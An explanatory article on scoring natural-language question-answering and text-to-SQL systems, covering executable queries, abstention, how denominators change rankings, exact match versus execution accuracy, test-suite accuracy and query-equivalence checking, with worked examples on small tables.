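# Scoring question-answering systems on the answers they deliver: executable outputs, abstention and the cost of wrong answers

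## From a question to a query to an answer

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many of these systems turn the question into a formal query, run it on a database and show the user the result. Lunar, the best-known prototype of the late sixties and early seventies, let people ask in English about the chemistry of moon rocks. By the time *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) surveyed the field, there were dozens of research systems and a few commercial ones. Programmers wrote the language rules of the early systems by hand. Today a large language model usually writes the query, and firms such as Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft sell such assistants to people who may never look at the query.

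People who build or buy such a system need to know both how many questions it answers correctly and what happens to the rest. Some get a wrong answer, some an error message and some a refusal, and these do very different amounts of harm. Following one question from start to finish helps show where these outcomes come from.

### One question in two query languages

Mami, Graux and colleagues (2019), in *The Query Translation Landscape*, use a handy test question: find the city of residence of all persons named Max. Suppose a database has a table called Person with these three rows:

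| name | birthplace | place |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Ulm | Lyon |
| Max | Riga | Graz |
| Ada | Turin | Turin |

A person can see the answer, Lyon and Graz. A computer needs an instruction. In SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, one line will do:

```sql
SELECT place FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'
```

In the query `SELECT place FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'`, `FROM Person` picks the table, `WHERE name = 'Max'` keeps only the rows with that name, and `SELECT place` returns the `place` column of those rows.

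Some databases have no tables. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a thing, a property and a value, such as "person 1, city, Lyon". SPARQL is the query language for graphs in a common format called RDF, and the same request looks like this:

```sparql
SELECT ?c WHERE { ?p :type :Person . ?p :name "Max" . ?p :city ?c }
```

Words that start with a question mark are variables. The braces contain three patterns: some p is a person, p has the name Max, and p has the city c. The database finds every combination of p and c that makes all three true, and returns the values of c. The bare colons abbreviate a web address, which a complete query spells out in an opening line. *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), published by the web's standards body, W3C, sets out the rules of the language. The next version, *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), was still a draft in June 2026.

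Each of these lines is an **intermediate query**, the formal expression that a system writes and runs to get its answer. It need not be a database query. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, turns the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" into max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which a computer evaluates to 7. Researchers in semantic parsing call such an expression a logical form.

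The choice of query language matters less than one might expect, because one question can have equivalent queries in several languages. In *Spider4SSC & S2CLite*, Vejvar and Fujimoto (2025) built a dataset that pairs each question with a query in SQL, one in SPARQL and one in Cypher, which is used for a different kind of graph database than SPARQL. They kept a question only if all three queries returned the same result, which left 4,496 of 7,893 questions. They dropped most of the others because the results had different values or extra columns, or because one of the databases returned nothing. It would therefore be rash to assume that two queries agree before running both.

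### From the question to the screen

Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, divide the work into query synthesis, query execution and answer generation.

For synthesis, the language model needs the question and some description of the database, usually the names of its tables and columns. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the table definitions of an insurance database, one of 43 business questions, and an instruction to return only the query. Many errors are possible at this step. For example, the question about Max contains the word "city", but the table has columns called "place" and "birthplace", and the model has to choose between them. It doesn't need information about where anyone lives, because the query retrieves that from the database. Liang uses the primes example to make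 the same point, that one can understand a question without working out the answer.

The text of the query then goes to the database. In PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database system, a parser checks the text against the grammar of SQL and builds a tree from it, according to the manual page *The Path of a Query*. A query that obeys the grammar is **well-formed**. Misspelling SELECT as SELCT or leaving out a closing quotation mark makes it malformed. If a system must deliver its output in a fixed format, being well-formed also includes following that format.

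A query that passes the grammar check can still fail. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, a separate process then works out which tables and functions the query refers to. If the model had written SELECT city instead of SELECT place, the grammar would be correct, but the database would return an error because Person has no column called city. Punctuation can cause the same kind of error. Mami and colleagues put Max in double quotes in their SQL version, which some database systems accept, but PostgreSQL treats a word in double quotes as a column name, and there is no column called Max.

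A query is **executable** if it runs against the database without an error or a timeout. The evaluator sets the time limit; Sequeda and colleagues counted any computation longer than 60 seconds as a failure. A syntactically correct query can still fail, as the missing column shows, so Androutsopoulos and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote that formal query languages guarantee an answer to any such query.

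If the query runs successfully, the database returns a result, in this case a column containing two cities. A result can also be empty. In an example from the SPARQL standard, the data contain the word "cat" tagged as English, and the query looks for "cat" without the tag. The query is well-formed and runs without error, but it returns nothing because SPARQL treats the tagged and untagged words as different values. *SafeQL* (2026), which presents a method for repairing SQL written by language models, points out that many benchmarks nevertheless treat an empty result as an error.

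The last step is to turn the query result into a sentence for the user, such as "The people named Max live in Lyon and Graz." Text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into SQL, stops before this step and returns the table. Products for people who do not read tables often add the step with another call to the language model, which can introduce new errors. When Biswal and colleagues tested such a pipeline, the database sometimes returned more rows than the model could process. When asked for information about the races at the Sepang circuit in Malaysia, the pipeline did not use the database and answered from what the model had learned in training.

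### Who decides what is right

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each of which needs a right answer. That answer is usually the result of a **reference query**, which the benchmark's makers wrote or approved. Sequeda and colleagues had human experts write each reference query in both SQL and SPARQL, and required the two versions to return the same result on the sample data. They then ran the model's query and the reference query and compared the results, ignoring column headings and the order of rows and columns.

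An answer that counts as right may still be wrong, because experts make mistakes in reference queries. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates that 17.5 percent of the 508 questions it examined have a defective reference query, with an interval from 12.2 to 22.8 percent. One of them is "Which model saves the most gasoline?" The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns citroen. A language model converted them to numbers first, returned mazda, and was marked wrong. The estimate is not definitive, since it rests on an audit by an AI system, but confirming a mistake like the one about gasoline doesn't take an expert. In what follows, "right" means agreement with the reference unless the context makes another meaning clear.

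### Four ways it can end

The system may deliver a right answer. It may deliver the result of a query that is **executable but wrong**, meaning that the query runs but its result does not answer the question. It may have no result to deliver because the query is malformed or fails in the database. Or it may decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Crashes and empty results do not count as abstention because the system has not decided to decline.

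Users and software can both tell at once that a query has failed, provided the system passes on the error message. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper about improving text-to-SQL systems with hints drawn from their past errors, mainly distinguishes invalid queries, which the database engine reports, from queries that run but return incorrect data, which go unnoticed until somebody compares the result with a known answer or checks it by hand. A failed query may still be nearly correct. Sequeda and colleagues found queries for the average number of days between two dates that had the right idea but failed on the syntax of the date function.

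The user can see a refusal just as easily, but often cannot see the reason for it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noticed this thirty years ago, when people kept rephrasing questions about salaries to systems that had no information on salaries because they thought the wording was at fault. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes how commercial assistants differ in when they refuse. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question if its classifier marks it as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks the user to clarify when the people who set it up have told it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent relies on the instructions its authors wrote.

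That leaves the executable but wrong query, and here the user is in trouble. Take the table of persons again and let the model pick the wrong column:

```sql
SELECT birthplace FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'
```

The database returns Ulm and Riga. Both are real cities, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the right answer. Liang's example has the same weakness. Before training, the article's small grammar allows "largest" to mean either max or min, and the min version runs without error and returns 2. Readers can see that 2 is wrong because they already know the primes below ten, but people query a database when they do not know the answer.

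Some of the faulty SQL queries that Sequeda and colleagues found from GPT-4 would be rejected by a database, while others would run without an error. The rejected ones used columns that did not exist in the table. Others filtered on a value that appeared nowhere in the data, which typically returns nothing. Some joined tables in ways that looked plausible but did not match the design of the database, which can return many rows that pair the wrong records. For a question about claim numbers, one query returned the column Claim_Identifier instead of company_claim_number, which held the claim number, a mistake that an insurance clerk might catch.

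Xu and colleagues conclude that users who do not read SQL are safe when a query fails, but in danger when it runs and returns a plausible number that means something else. Their example is subtler than a query that uses the wrong column. If two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six, there are two ways to calculate the average rental price per day. Averaging the daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. They put a question of this form to four current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All four averaged the daily prices, two mentioned that there was a choice, and one also gave the other figure. Whether $2.00 is wrong depends on what the person asking had in mind, so "executable but wrong" is a less clear category than the birthplaces case suggests. The user is in much the same position in both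 cases, because the number looks fine either way.

### Two systems to compare

Two imaginary systems, A and B, each receive 100 questions. All the questions are answerable, meaning that the database contains the information needed to answer them. Unanswerable questions are a separate problem. The results are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70 | 60 |
| Executable but wrong | 25 | 5 |
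| Query does not run | 5 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |

A gives its users ten more right answers than B, but also twenty more wrong ones that look just like right ones. Both systems have the same five failures, which everyone can see. B can be pictured as A with a cautious filter that withholds thirty answers, ten right and twenty wrong. Researchers describe this trade-off using coverage (the share of questions for which the system delivers an answer) and selective risk (the share of delivered answers that are wrong). Both are lower for B.

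Someone browsing a film catalogue would probably choose system A and tolerate its mistakes, while someone entering the numbers into an insurer's accounts might well prefer system B and accept having to look up thirty answers by hand. Which system scores higher depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes a wrong answer compared with no answer, and on whether it counts unanswered questions at all.

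## Counting only the outputs that run

System A delivered an answer to 95 of its 100 questions and system B to 65, so the evaluator has to decide how to score the remaining questions. An **answer gate** (not an established term) is a rule that counts an output as an answer only if it is well-formed and executable. Researchers who use such a rule usually describe it in a line or two about their metrics, but the rule can affect which system ranks higher.

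### What an output has to get through

A gate can make up to four checks: that the query is grammatical, that the tables and columns it names exist, that it finishes within the time limit, and that it returns something. The question about people named Max illustrates each failure.

| Query | First check it fails |
|---|---|
| `SELCT place FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'` | Grammar |
| `SELECT city FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'` | Names, since Person has no column called city |
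| A query that pairs every row with every other row in a table of ten million people | Time limit |
| `SELECT place FROM Person WHERE name = 'Maximilian'` | Returning something |
| `SELECT birthplace FROM Person WHERE name = 'Max'` | None |

The last query gets through everything and is still wrong. A gate only tests whether there is an answer to mark.

A query is executable if it passes the first three checks. Many evaluators add the fourth because they often receive only a list of answers, and an empty list looks the same whether the query crashed or ran and found nothing. This check also rejects correct empty results, a problem that a later section discusses.

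Systems that write no query can face a gate too. If a language model must answer in JSON, a common text format for structured data, the gate is whether the evaluator's program can read the output. Sometimes that program fails. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to particular cases. In one that asks for an amount of tax, a model answered $259,487.13 where the reference was $259,487. The scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the number, so it read the answer as nearly 26 million and rejected it. Xiao and Cai fixed this fault and a smaller one in how the program handled zeros, then rescored the same responses. For each of three models, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

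Benchmark makers and users often filter the reference queries too. In *MARS*, Srivastava, Vollmers and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to write SPARQL. They first removed every question whose reference query failed or returned nothing on their copy of Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. One benchmark shrank from 394 questions to 382, another from about 6,000 to 4,624. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in 18 languages and discarded reference queries that returned no answers or more than 200. Such filtering changes what the benchmark tests, because it removes questions with no answer or very many answers, but it doesn't reward any system for failing, because the same questions are removed for every system.

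### Zero, dropped or neutral

When an output fails the gate, the evaluator can score it zero, like a wrong answer, or drop the question from the denominator, so that the score covers only the questions with an answer. The evaluator can also count the failure as a neutral abstention, which earns nothing while a wrong answer loses points. Without a penalty for wrong answers, this is the same as scoring the failure zero. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, A would get 45 and B 55. A separate section covers such penalties.

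Scoring failures as zero puts A ahead of B, 70 percent to 60 percent. Dropping each system's unanswered questions puts B ahead, with 92.3 percent (60 of 65) to A's 73.7 percent (70 of 95).

The ranking depends on which questions the evaluator drops. Suppose the evaluator drops each system's five failed queries but scores B's thirty refusals as zero. Then A has 70 out of 95 and B has 60 out of 95, or 63.2 percent, so A leads again. This reversal comes entirely from how B's refusals are scored, so a paper that reports accuracy "on answered questions" needs to state how it treated refusals.

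One way to see what separates zero from dropping is to ask how the system would have done if all its queries had run. Let r be the share of questions whose queries ran, a the accuracy on those, and x the accuracy the system would have had on the rest. Its accuracy on the whole test would have been

ra + (1 − r)x.

Scoring failures as zero amounts to setting x = 0, and dropping them amounts to setting x = a. As an estimate of ability, zero is too harsh if the failed queries were nearly right, and dropping them is too generous if they belonged to harder questions. But as a record of what users received, scoring them as zero requires no guess about x, because users received nothing from the failed queries.

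### Precision and recall in semantic parsing

Zettlemoyer and Collins were already reporting both kinds of number in 2005, in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*. They trained a program to translate English questions into logical forms and tested it on questions for two databases, one of US geography and one of job listings. They defined precision as the share of sentences the program could parse that got the correct logical form, and recall as the share of all test sentences that did.

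On the job questions, precision was 97.36 percent and recall 79.29 percent. There were 140 test sentences, and the percentages fit 111 correct out of 114 parsed. So the program got three sentences wrong and produced nothing for 26. On the geography questions, precision was 96.25 percent and recall was again 79.29 percent.

In this case, the filtering happened before any database query. A sentence failed if the program's grammar could not build a logical form for it, and an output counted as correct if the whole logical form was right, regardless of the answer it would have returned. The program also did not abstain by design, unlike PRECISE, a system from the same period that a later section describes.

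Zettlemoyer and Collins compared their program with an earlier one called COCKTAIL, which had precision of 93.25 percent and recall of 79.84 percent on the job questions. The new program's precision was four points higher, but its recall was slightly lower, so recall alone would not have shown an advance. The new program also had to learn for itself the links between words and database terms, while COCKTAIL started with a fairly extensive dictionary of them, so there was a good case for calling the new program an advance.

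### What an empty answer is worth

Questions about knowledge graphs often have several right answers, so precision and recall can also be measured within a single question. The question about Max has two right answers, Lyon and Graz. If a system returns only Lyon, its precision P is 1, because everything it returned is right, and its recall R is ½, because it found half of the right answers. They are usually combined as F1, the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which here is ⅔.

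If the system returns nothing, recall is 0. Precision is zero right answers out of zero returned, or 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator has to choose a value for it.

Purkayastha, Dana and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation*, describe two choices for the precision score when a system returns nothing. A precision of 0 gives the ordinary Macro F1, where "macro" means averaged over questions. A precision of 1, presumably chosen because a system that returned nothing returned nothing false, gives Macro F1 QALD, named after Question Answering over Linked Data, a series of contests for such systems. They credit this measure to the report on the ninth contest, Usbeck, Gusmita and colleagues (2018), *9th Challenge on Question Answering over Linked Data (QALD-9)*.

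By their stated definition, this choice should make no difference. They say they compute F1 for each question and then average, and a question with precision 1 and recall 0 still has an F1 of 0. Yet gAnswer scores 29.8 on Macro F1 and 43.0 on Macro F1 QALD, while WDAqua rises only from 25.0 to 28.9. The QALD scores probably come from averaging precision and recall over all the questions first and then combining the two averages. If so, gAnswer must have returned nothing for about a third of the questions and WDAqua for about one in twenty, and gAnswer's lead grows from 4.8 points to 14.1 because the QALD score rewards empty answers.

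Srivastava and colleagues use the same name, Macro F1 QALD, for a different measure. They describe it as considering only the questions for which the system predicted an answer, so the others are dropped from the denominator. The two versions can give very different scores for the same outputs. For example, if each question has one answer that is either right or wrong, and system B's 35 unanswered questions get a precision of 1, its average precision is 0.95 and its average recall is 0.60, for an F1 of 0.735. If those questions are excluded, its score is 0.923.

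Srivastava and colleagues computed their scores with GERBIL QA, an online platform. *Benchmarking Question Answering Systems* (Usbeck, Röder and colleagues, 2016), which originally described the platform, lists micro and macro versions of precision, recall and F1, along with running time and a separate count of system errors, but no QALD variant. Srivastava and colleagues note that the platform's scoring code changed in 2024 and again in 2026, which may explain part of the disagreement. A Macro F1 QALD score is hard to compare with others unless the paper reporting it explains how it was computed.

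### A score that mixes both denominators

Orogat, Liu and El-Roby (2021), in *CBench*, a toolkit for testing systems that query knowledge graphs, use definitions closer to those of 2005. Their global precision is the number of questions answered correctly divided by the number with a non-empty answer, and their global recall is the number correct divided by all the questions. Global F1 combines the two. With C correct answers, S non-empty answers and Q questions, it simplifies to

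2C / (S + Q).

For A this is 140/195, or 0.718, and for B it is 120/165, or 0.727. B wins by less than a point.

The formula also shows why the result is so close. Each additional answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so answering raises the score on average when the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For A, that threshold is about 36 percent. The thirty answers that B withheld were right a third of the time, just below the threshold, so withholding them helped slightly. A system with a global F1 of 0.2 gains on average from any guess with a better than 10 percent chance of being right, so weak systems can guess much more freely than strong ones without lowering their expected score.

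Orogat and colleagues think it is misleading to report only global F1, as many papers do. On the QALD-9 questions, gAnswer leads WDAqua by 0.44 to 0.43 on global F1. On micro F1, which pools the individual answers from all the questions so that long lists count for more, WDAqua leads by 0.20 to 0.10. The definition of "correct" also affects the scores. In that comparison, a question counts as correct if its own F1 is above zero, so one right city in a long list of wrong ones is enough. Raising the threshold to 0.1 lowers both systems' scores by 0.04, and raising it further brings the total drop to 0.12 for WDAqua and 0.09 for gAnswer.

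### Reporting the gate separately

Shen and colleagues handle failures the most transparently in this group. They count an output as valid only if it parses under the benchmark's grammar and runs without an error. They score invalid outputs as zero and report the share of valid outputs separately, as Valid%. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open language model, has a Macro F1 of 41.4, with 93.8 percent of its outputs valid. Because invalid outputs add nothing to the score, dividing 41.4 by 0.938 gives the average for the valid outputs, 44.1.

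That division also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that executability is the main bottleneck on this task. If all of Qwen's invalid outputs had been valid and as accurate as the rest, its score would have risen by less than three points. Qwen lost most of its points on queries that ran but returned the wrong results.

The running example shows how far apart these rules can be. Each question again has a single answer that is either right or wrong.

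| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right out of all questions (recall in Zettlemoyer and Collins; the zero rule of Shen and colleagues) | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Failed queries dropped, refusals scored zero | 73.7 | 63.2 |
| Global F1 (Orogat and colleagues) | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Macro F1 QALD, empty answers given precision 1 and averages taken before combining (the likely method behind the scores in Purkayastha and colleagues) | 72.4 | 73.5 |
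| Right out of the answers delivered (global precision; Macro F1 QALD as Srivastava and colleagues describe it) | 73.7 | 92.3 |

In text-to-SQL, the score in the last row is called conditional execution accuracy, the share of executable queries that return the right result. A nearly always delivers an output, so its scores stay within four points of each other, while B's vary by more than thirty. The more often a system delivers no output, the more its score depends on the evaluator's scoring rule.

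### The case for leaving failures out

The last row gives the share of delivered answers that are right, which is 73.7 percent for A and 92.3 percent for B. Somebody with a number on the screen wants to know how likely it is to be right, and accuracy over all questions can't tell them. A system with 70 right answers and 30 error messages gets 70 percent, and so does a system with 70 right answers and 30 plausible wrong ones. Only the second would put a false figure into somebody's accounts, because users who see an error message aren't misled by it.

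A gate also helps developers diagnose errors. In another of Xiao and Cai's experiments, OpenAI's GPT6 Luna calculated the correct amount of property left exposed to creditors and gave it in prose, but lost the point because it did not put the amount in the required JSON. That failure needs a different fix from an error in law or arithmetic, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two.

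FactNet suggests that malformed queries with sensible content can be common. Shen and colleagues tested a smaller model, trained for the task, with and without grammar-guided decoding, which blocks the model at each step from choosing any piece of text that could not lead to a grammatical query. With the technique, the share of valid outputs rose from 88.5 to 95.2 percent, and Macro F1 rose by 3.2 points. If the technique changed only the invalid outputs, the newly valid ones must have averaged an F1 of about 48, which is better than Qwen's average over its valid outputs. This figure is rough, because the technique may well have changed other outputs too.

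These are good reasons to count failures separately, but weaker reasons to publish only a score that excludes them. In an extreme case, a system that answers one easy question correctly and crashes on the other 99 has a conditional accuracy of 100 percent.

### Which questions go missing

A system usually fails on some kinds of question more than others, and if those are the hard ones, dropping the failures inflates its score. Dropping random failures would do little harm, since the smaller sample would make the score noisier without biasing it.

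Zettlemoyer and Collins found, for example, that the 2005 parser failed on complex sentences such as "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because it could not connect "run" with a "through" that had moved to the front. During development it failed to parse about 9 percent of its training sentences for similar reasons, and they thought this was almost certainly a major cause of its lower recall on the test. Its 97 percent precision therefore measures its accuracy on sentences with simpler grammar.

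The missing questions need not be hard for a person, however. On one benchmark, the system that Srivastava and colleagues tested answered 99 of 127 questions and got 60 right, which is 60.6 percent of the questions it answered but only 47.2 percent of all the questions. On another, it answered 289 of 382 and got 202 right, which is 69.9 percent of those it answered but only 52.9 percent of the total. One of the unanswered questions was "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" The query-writing step often returned nothing when a question asked for a date or a year, apparently to avoid giving a wrong one. The score on answered questions therefore leaves out many questions about dates, which makes it a poor guide for a user who mostly asks about them.

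The running example has the same problem, and there the filter is the only difference between the systems. B is A with a filter, so both write the same queries, and A got the same 60 right on the 65 questions that B answered. The difference between 92.3 and 73.7 percent therefore measures only how well the filter chose. That is useful to know, but a reader who sees the two percentages in a leaderboard would probably take them for a difference in skill at SQL.

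### From first place to last

ConditionalQA is a benchmark of questions about policy documents, where a right answer may hold only under certain conditions. Xiao and Cai found that its official scoring program silently drops questions with no prediction from the denominator, while wrong predictions still count against the model. A system marks a question as unanswerable by submitting an empty list, which the program scores normally, so a missing prediction does not mean that the system judged the question unanswerable.

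Three models were given 285 questions and asked for answers in JSON. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had a usable entry for every question, GPT6 Luna lacked one for 24, and Google's Gemma 4 31B lacked one for 53. The same files were then scored twice, once with the official program and once with missing entries counted as zero.

| Model | Questions scored by the official program | Answer F1, official | Answer F1, missing counted as zero |
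|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 65.81 | 65.81 |
| GPT6 Luna | 261 | 61.97 | 56.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 66.22 | 53.91 |

Gemma went from the highest answer F1 of the three to the lowest, although its output did not change. The same happened on two of the three other measures Xiao and Cai computed, both of which also score the conditions attached to an answer.

Gemma might not have ranked first even if all its answers had been formatted correctly. By the formula given earlier, to keep its lead over Haiku on all 285 questions, its 53 missing answers would have had to average at least 64.0, almost as high as the answers it did submit. There is slight evidence that they would have fallen short. Gemma lost 15 of the 63 questions whose answers carry conditions (24 percent) but only 17 percent of the others, and Luna also lost a larger share of the questions with conditions. The numbers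 are small and the differences mild, so the missing questions may have been only a little harder than average. Even that would have been enough to put Gemma behind Haiku, because its lead was only 0.41 of a point.

Neither the corrected order nor the official one is a lasting ranking of the models, because the missing entries came from Xiao and Cai's own JSON set-up and each model answered each question only once. The fault also does not affect every published ConditionalQA score. Xiao and Cai rescored eight complete prediction files from an earlier study, and all the results stayed the same. The official program makes scoring errors only when entries are missing, so the fault is easy to overlook.

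Mismatched denominators may also explain a result in the paper by Srivastava and colleagues. On one multilingual benchmark, their system scores 71.93 in French, while GRASP, the strongest rival, scores 12.38, although GRASP scores between 52 and 66 in most of the other languages. They attribute the gap to the small number of French questions, 23 against 127 in English, which lets a few answers swing the score. But all four rivals score below 18.1 in French, which is what a perfect system would get if it answered all 23 questions and the evaluator divided by 127. The same pattern appears in Armenian, which has 18 questions. If the rivals' scores do use the larger denominator, dividing by the actual number of questions would give GRASP about 68 in French, close behind Srivastava and colleagues' system, and about 72 in Armenian, ahead of their 65.96. This is an inference from the published scores.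 Srivastava and colleagues do not describe their calculation this way, though they do warn that F1 scores from different papers use different denominators and cannot be ranked against each other.

The remedies are easy to apply. A scoring program can reject an incomplete file, which Xiao and Cai mention as an alternative to counting the gaps as zero. They also ask anyone who excludes questions to publish both the original number of questions and the number kept. A reader can then convert a conditional score into a score over all questions with one line of arithmetic.

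## Comparing queries and comparing answers

The calculations so far assumed that each delivered answer was known to be right or wrong. When a system writes a query, an evaluator can judge it in two ways. **Exact match** compares the system's query with the reference query, so it rejects correct queries that are written differently. **Execution accuracy** is the share of questions for which the two queries return the same result. It counts a wrong query as correct if the query happens to return the right result on the test database.

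### Two questions about five people

Suppose a firm keeps this table, called Staff:

| name | city | age | bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Graz | 41 | 500 |
| Ivo | Lyon | 28 | 100 |
| Lea | Graz | 35 | 400 |
| Noa | Riga | 30 | 200 |
| Tom | Lyon | 24 | 300 |

Someone asks who is 30 or older. The first line below is the reference query and the second is the system's.

```sql
SELECT name FROM Staff WHERE age >= 30
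SELECT name FROM Staff WHERE NOT age < 30
```

Exact match marks the system's query as wrong, although both queries return Eva, Lea and Noa. The two queries would return the same people on any other version of the table too, because an age that is not below 30 is at least 30, and both leave out anyone with no recorded age.

Next, someone asks for the average bonus.

```sql
SELECT AVG(bonus) FROM Staff
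SELECT SUM(bonus) / COUNT(*) FROM Staff
```

Both return 300. Suppose Uma then joins the firm and has no recorded bonus. `AVG` skips missing values, so the first query still gives 1,500 / 5 = 300. `COUNT(*)` counts every row, so the second gives 1,500 / 6 = 250. The first query averages over people with a recorded bonus and the second over the whole staff, but on the original five-row table, execution accuracy accepts either as a match for the other. *VeriPIE* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among candidate SQL queries, includes a handwritten check for models that use `AVG` when given the other formula.

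### Ways to compare two queries

The simplest form of exact match compares the two queries as strings and gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) calls it rigid because even reordering the conditions brings the score to 0. *OptiSQL* (2026) makes it less strict by first standardizing capitalization, spacing and the order of conditions joined by AND.

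A second form breaks each query into its clauses, such as SELECT, WHERE and ORDER BY, and compares the contents of each clause as a set. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes this as the method of Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes a third form, which parses both queries into trees that record how their parts nest and then compares the trees.

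None of these forms would accept `NOT age < 30` for `age >= 30` without a specific rule for that equivalence, and SQL has too many equivalences to list. Evaluators therefore tend to loosen the comparison, which makes it accept some wrong queries. Spider's official program ignored the values in a query, so `age >= 50` would have matched `age >= 30`. By accident, it also ignored the conditions that specify how two tables are joined.

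### What counts as the same result

Execution accuracy also has variants. BIRD, a newer text-to-SQL benchmark, turns each result into a set of rows, which discards their order and any duplicates. *UniQL* (2026) keeps duplicates, and keeps row order if the query specifies one. On the Staff table, `SELECT city FROM Staff` returns five rows and `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM Staff` returns three. These results match under BIRD's rule but not under UniQL's. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps duplicates but ignores column names and column order.

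The term "execution accuracy" also doesn't always mean the same thing. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) uses it for the share of queries that run without an error. By that measure the paper's untrained model scores 50 percent, but it returned exactly the right answer for only 7 percent of the questions.

### Many databases instead of one

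One way to reduce chance matches is to run both queries on several databases. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) describes how to choose the databases. Under its metric, **test-suite accuracy**, a query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in the suite.

Their program first makes near misses of the reference query, each with one change, such as a different number, column or comparison sign. For `age >= 30`, these include `age > 30` and `age >= 29`. The Staff table distinguishes the first from the reference query, because Noa is exactly 30, but not the second, because nobody is 29. The program then fills tables with random data, adding values from the reference query and values close to them. It keeps a database only if the reference query and a near miss give different results on it, and no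 earlier database had ruled out that near miss. The program generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept an average of 42 per question for the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set. Running the reference queries on all the kept databases takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with just over a minute on the original databases.

Zhong and colleagues then rescored the output of 21 systems, treating the suite's verdict as the truth. The figures are percentages of all questions.

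| Older score and its error | Average of 21 systems | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Clause match fails an equivalent query | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Clause match passes a different query | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Execution accuracy on the original database passes a different query | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The average error in execution accuracy rose from 3.6 percent on the easiest questions to 11.0 percent on the hardest, so this error matters more as systems attempt harder queries. The rates probably understate how faulty the scores were in practice, because Zhong and colleagues first fixed the official program's error with joined tables. They also accepted a system's query if it worked with the reference query's values substituted for its own, so the table does not include mistakes in values.

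Scoring with the suite is good but imperfect. Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that passed the suite but failed clause match, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference. They did not check queries that passed both. Random data can also be unrealistic. If a table of basketball games has a column for whether team A won, the program may generate a game that A lost despite having the higher score, and then fail a query that sensibly compares the scores. The suite may also miss differences in how queries handle missing values. The description of the random data mentions numbers and text but no blanks, and without blanks a suite would pass the two bonus queries as equivalent.

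How well a single database separates wrong queries from the reference query depends heavily on its contents. Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022), in *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*, found that the original database could separate 89.1 percent of near misses from the reference query for Spider, but 14.9 percent for a benchmark about films and 5.5 percent for one about academic papers. Empty results explain much of this. About half of the reference queries on the academic database returned nothing, so any other query that returned nothing matched them. Using more databases doesn't automatically help. For a benchmark about US geography, the suites from Zhong and colleagues separated only 52.6 percent of the near misses, fewer than the original database did, because a third of the reference queries returned nothing on any of the random databases. Osokin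 and colleagues built suites that ensured a non-empty result where possible, and these separated at least 95 percent of near misses on every benchmark with about two or three databases per query.

### Searching for a difference

Testing cannot prove that two queries return the same results on every possible database. The problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it for every pair of queries. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides tools for checking equivalence into two types. Some search for a proof that the queries are equivalent. Any pair they report as equivalent is equivalent, but they may fail to find a proof for other equivalent pairs. Others search for a counterexample, a small database on which the two queries return different results. A counterexample shows that the queries differ, but finding none rules out differences only on databases up to the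 size searched.

Ding and colleagues compare two queries about hotels. The first lists the hotels with fewer than four stars, then adds a list of the hotels that cost less than 500. The second gives only the hotels with fewer than four stars. A single hotel with five stars and a price of 400 is a counterexample, since only the first query returns it. Their tool, SQLUTION, turns each query into a formula for how many times a given row appears in the result, then uses a solver to look for a case where the two counts differ. It handled all 997 pairs of queries that they derived from Spider, 271 of which were not equivalent, while the best earlier tool of this type handled 716.

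*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used such a search to score the queries that ten systems had written for 1,533 BIRD questions. For each query that had passed on BIRD's own database, the program looked for a database with at most five rows per table on which the query and the reference query would return different results. It then ran both queries on any database it found to confirm the difference. The systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top system dropped to third.

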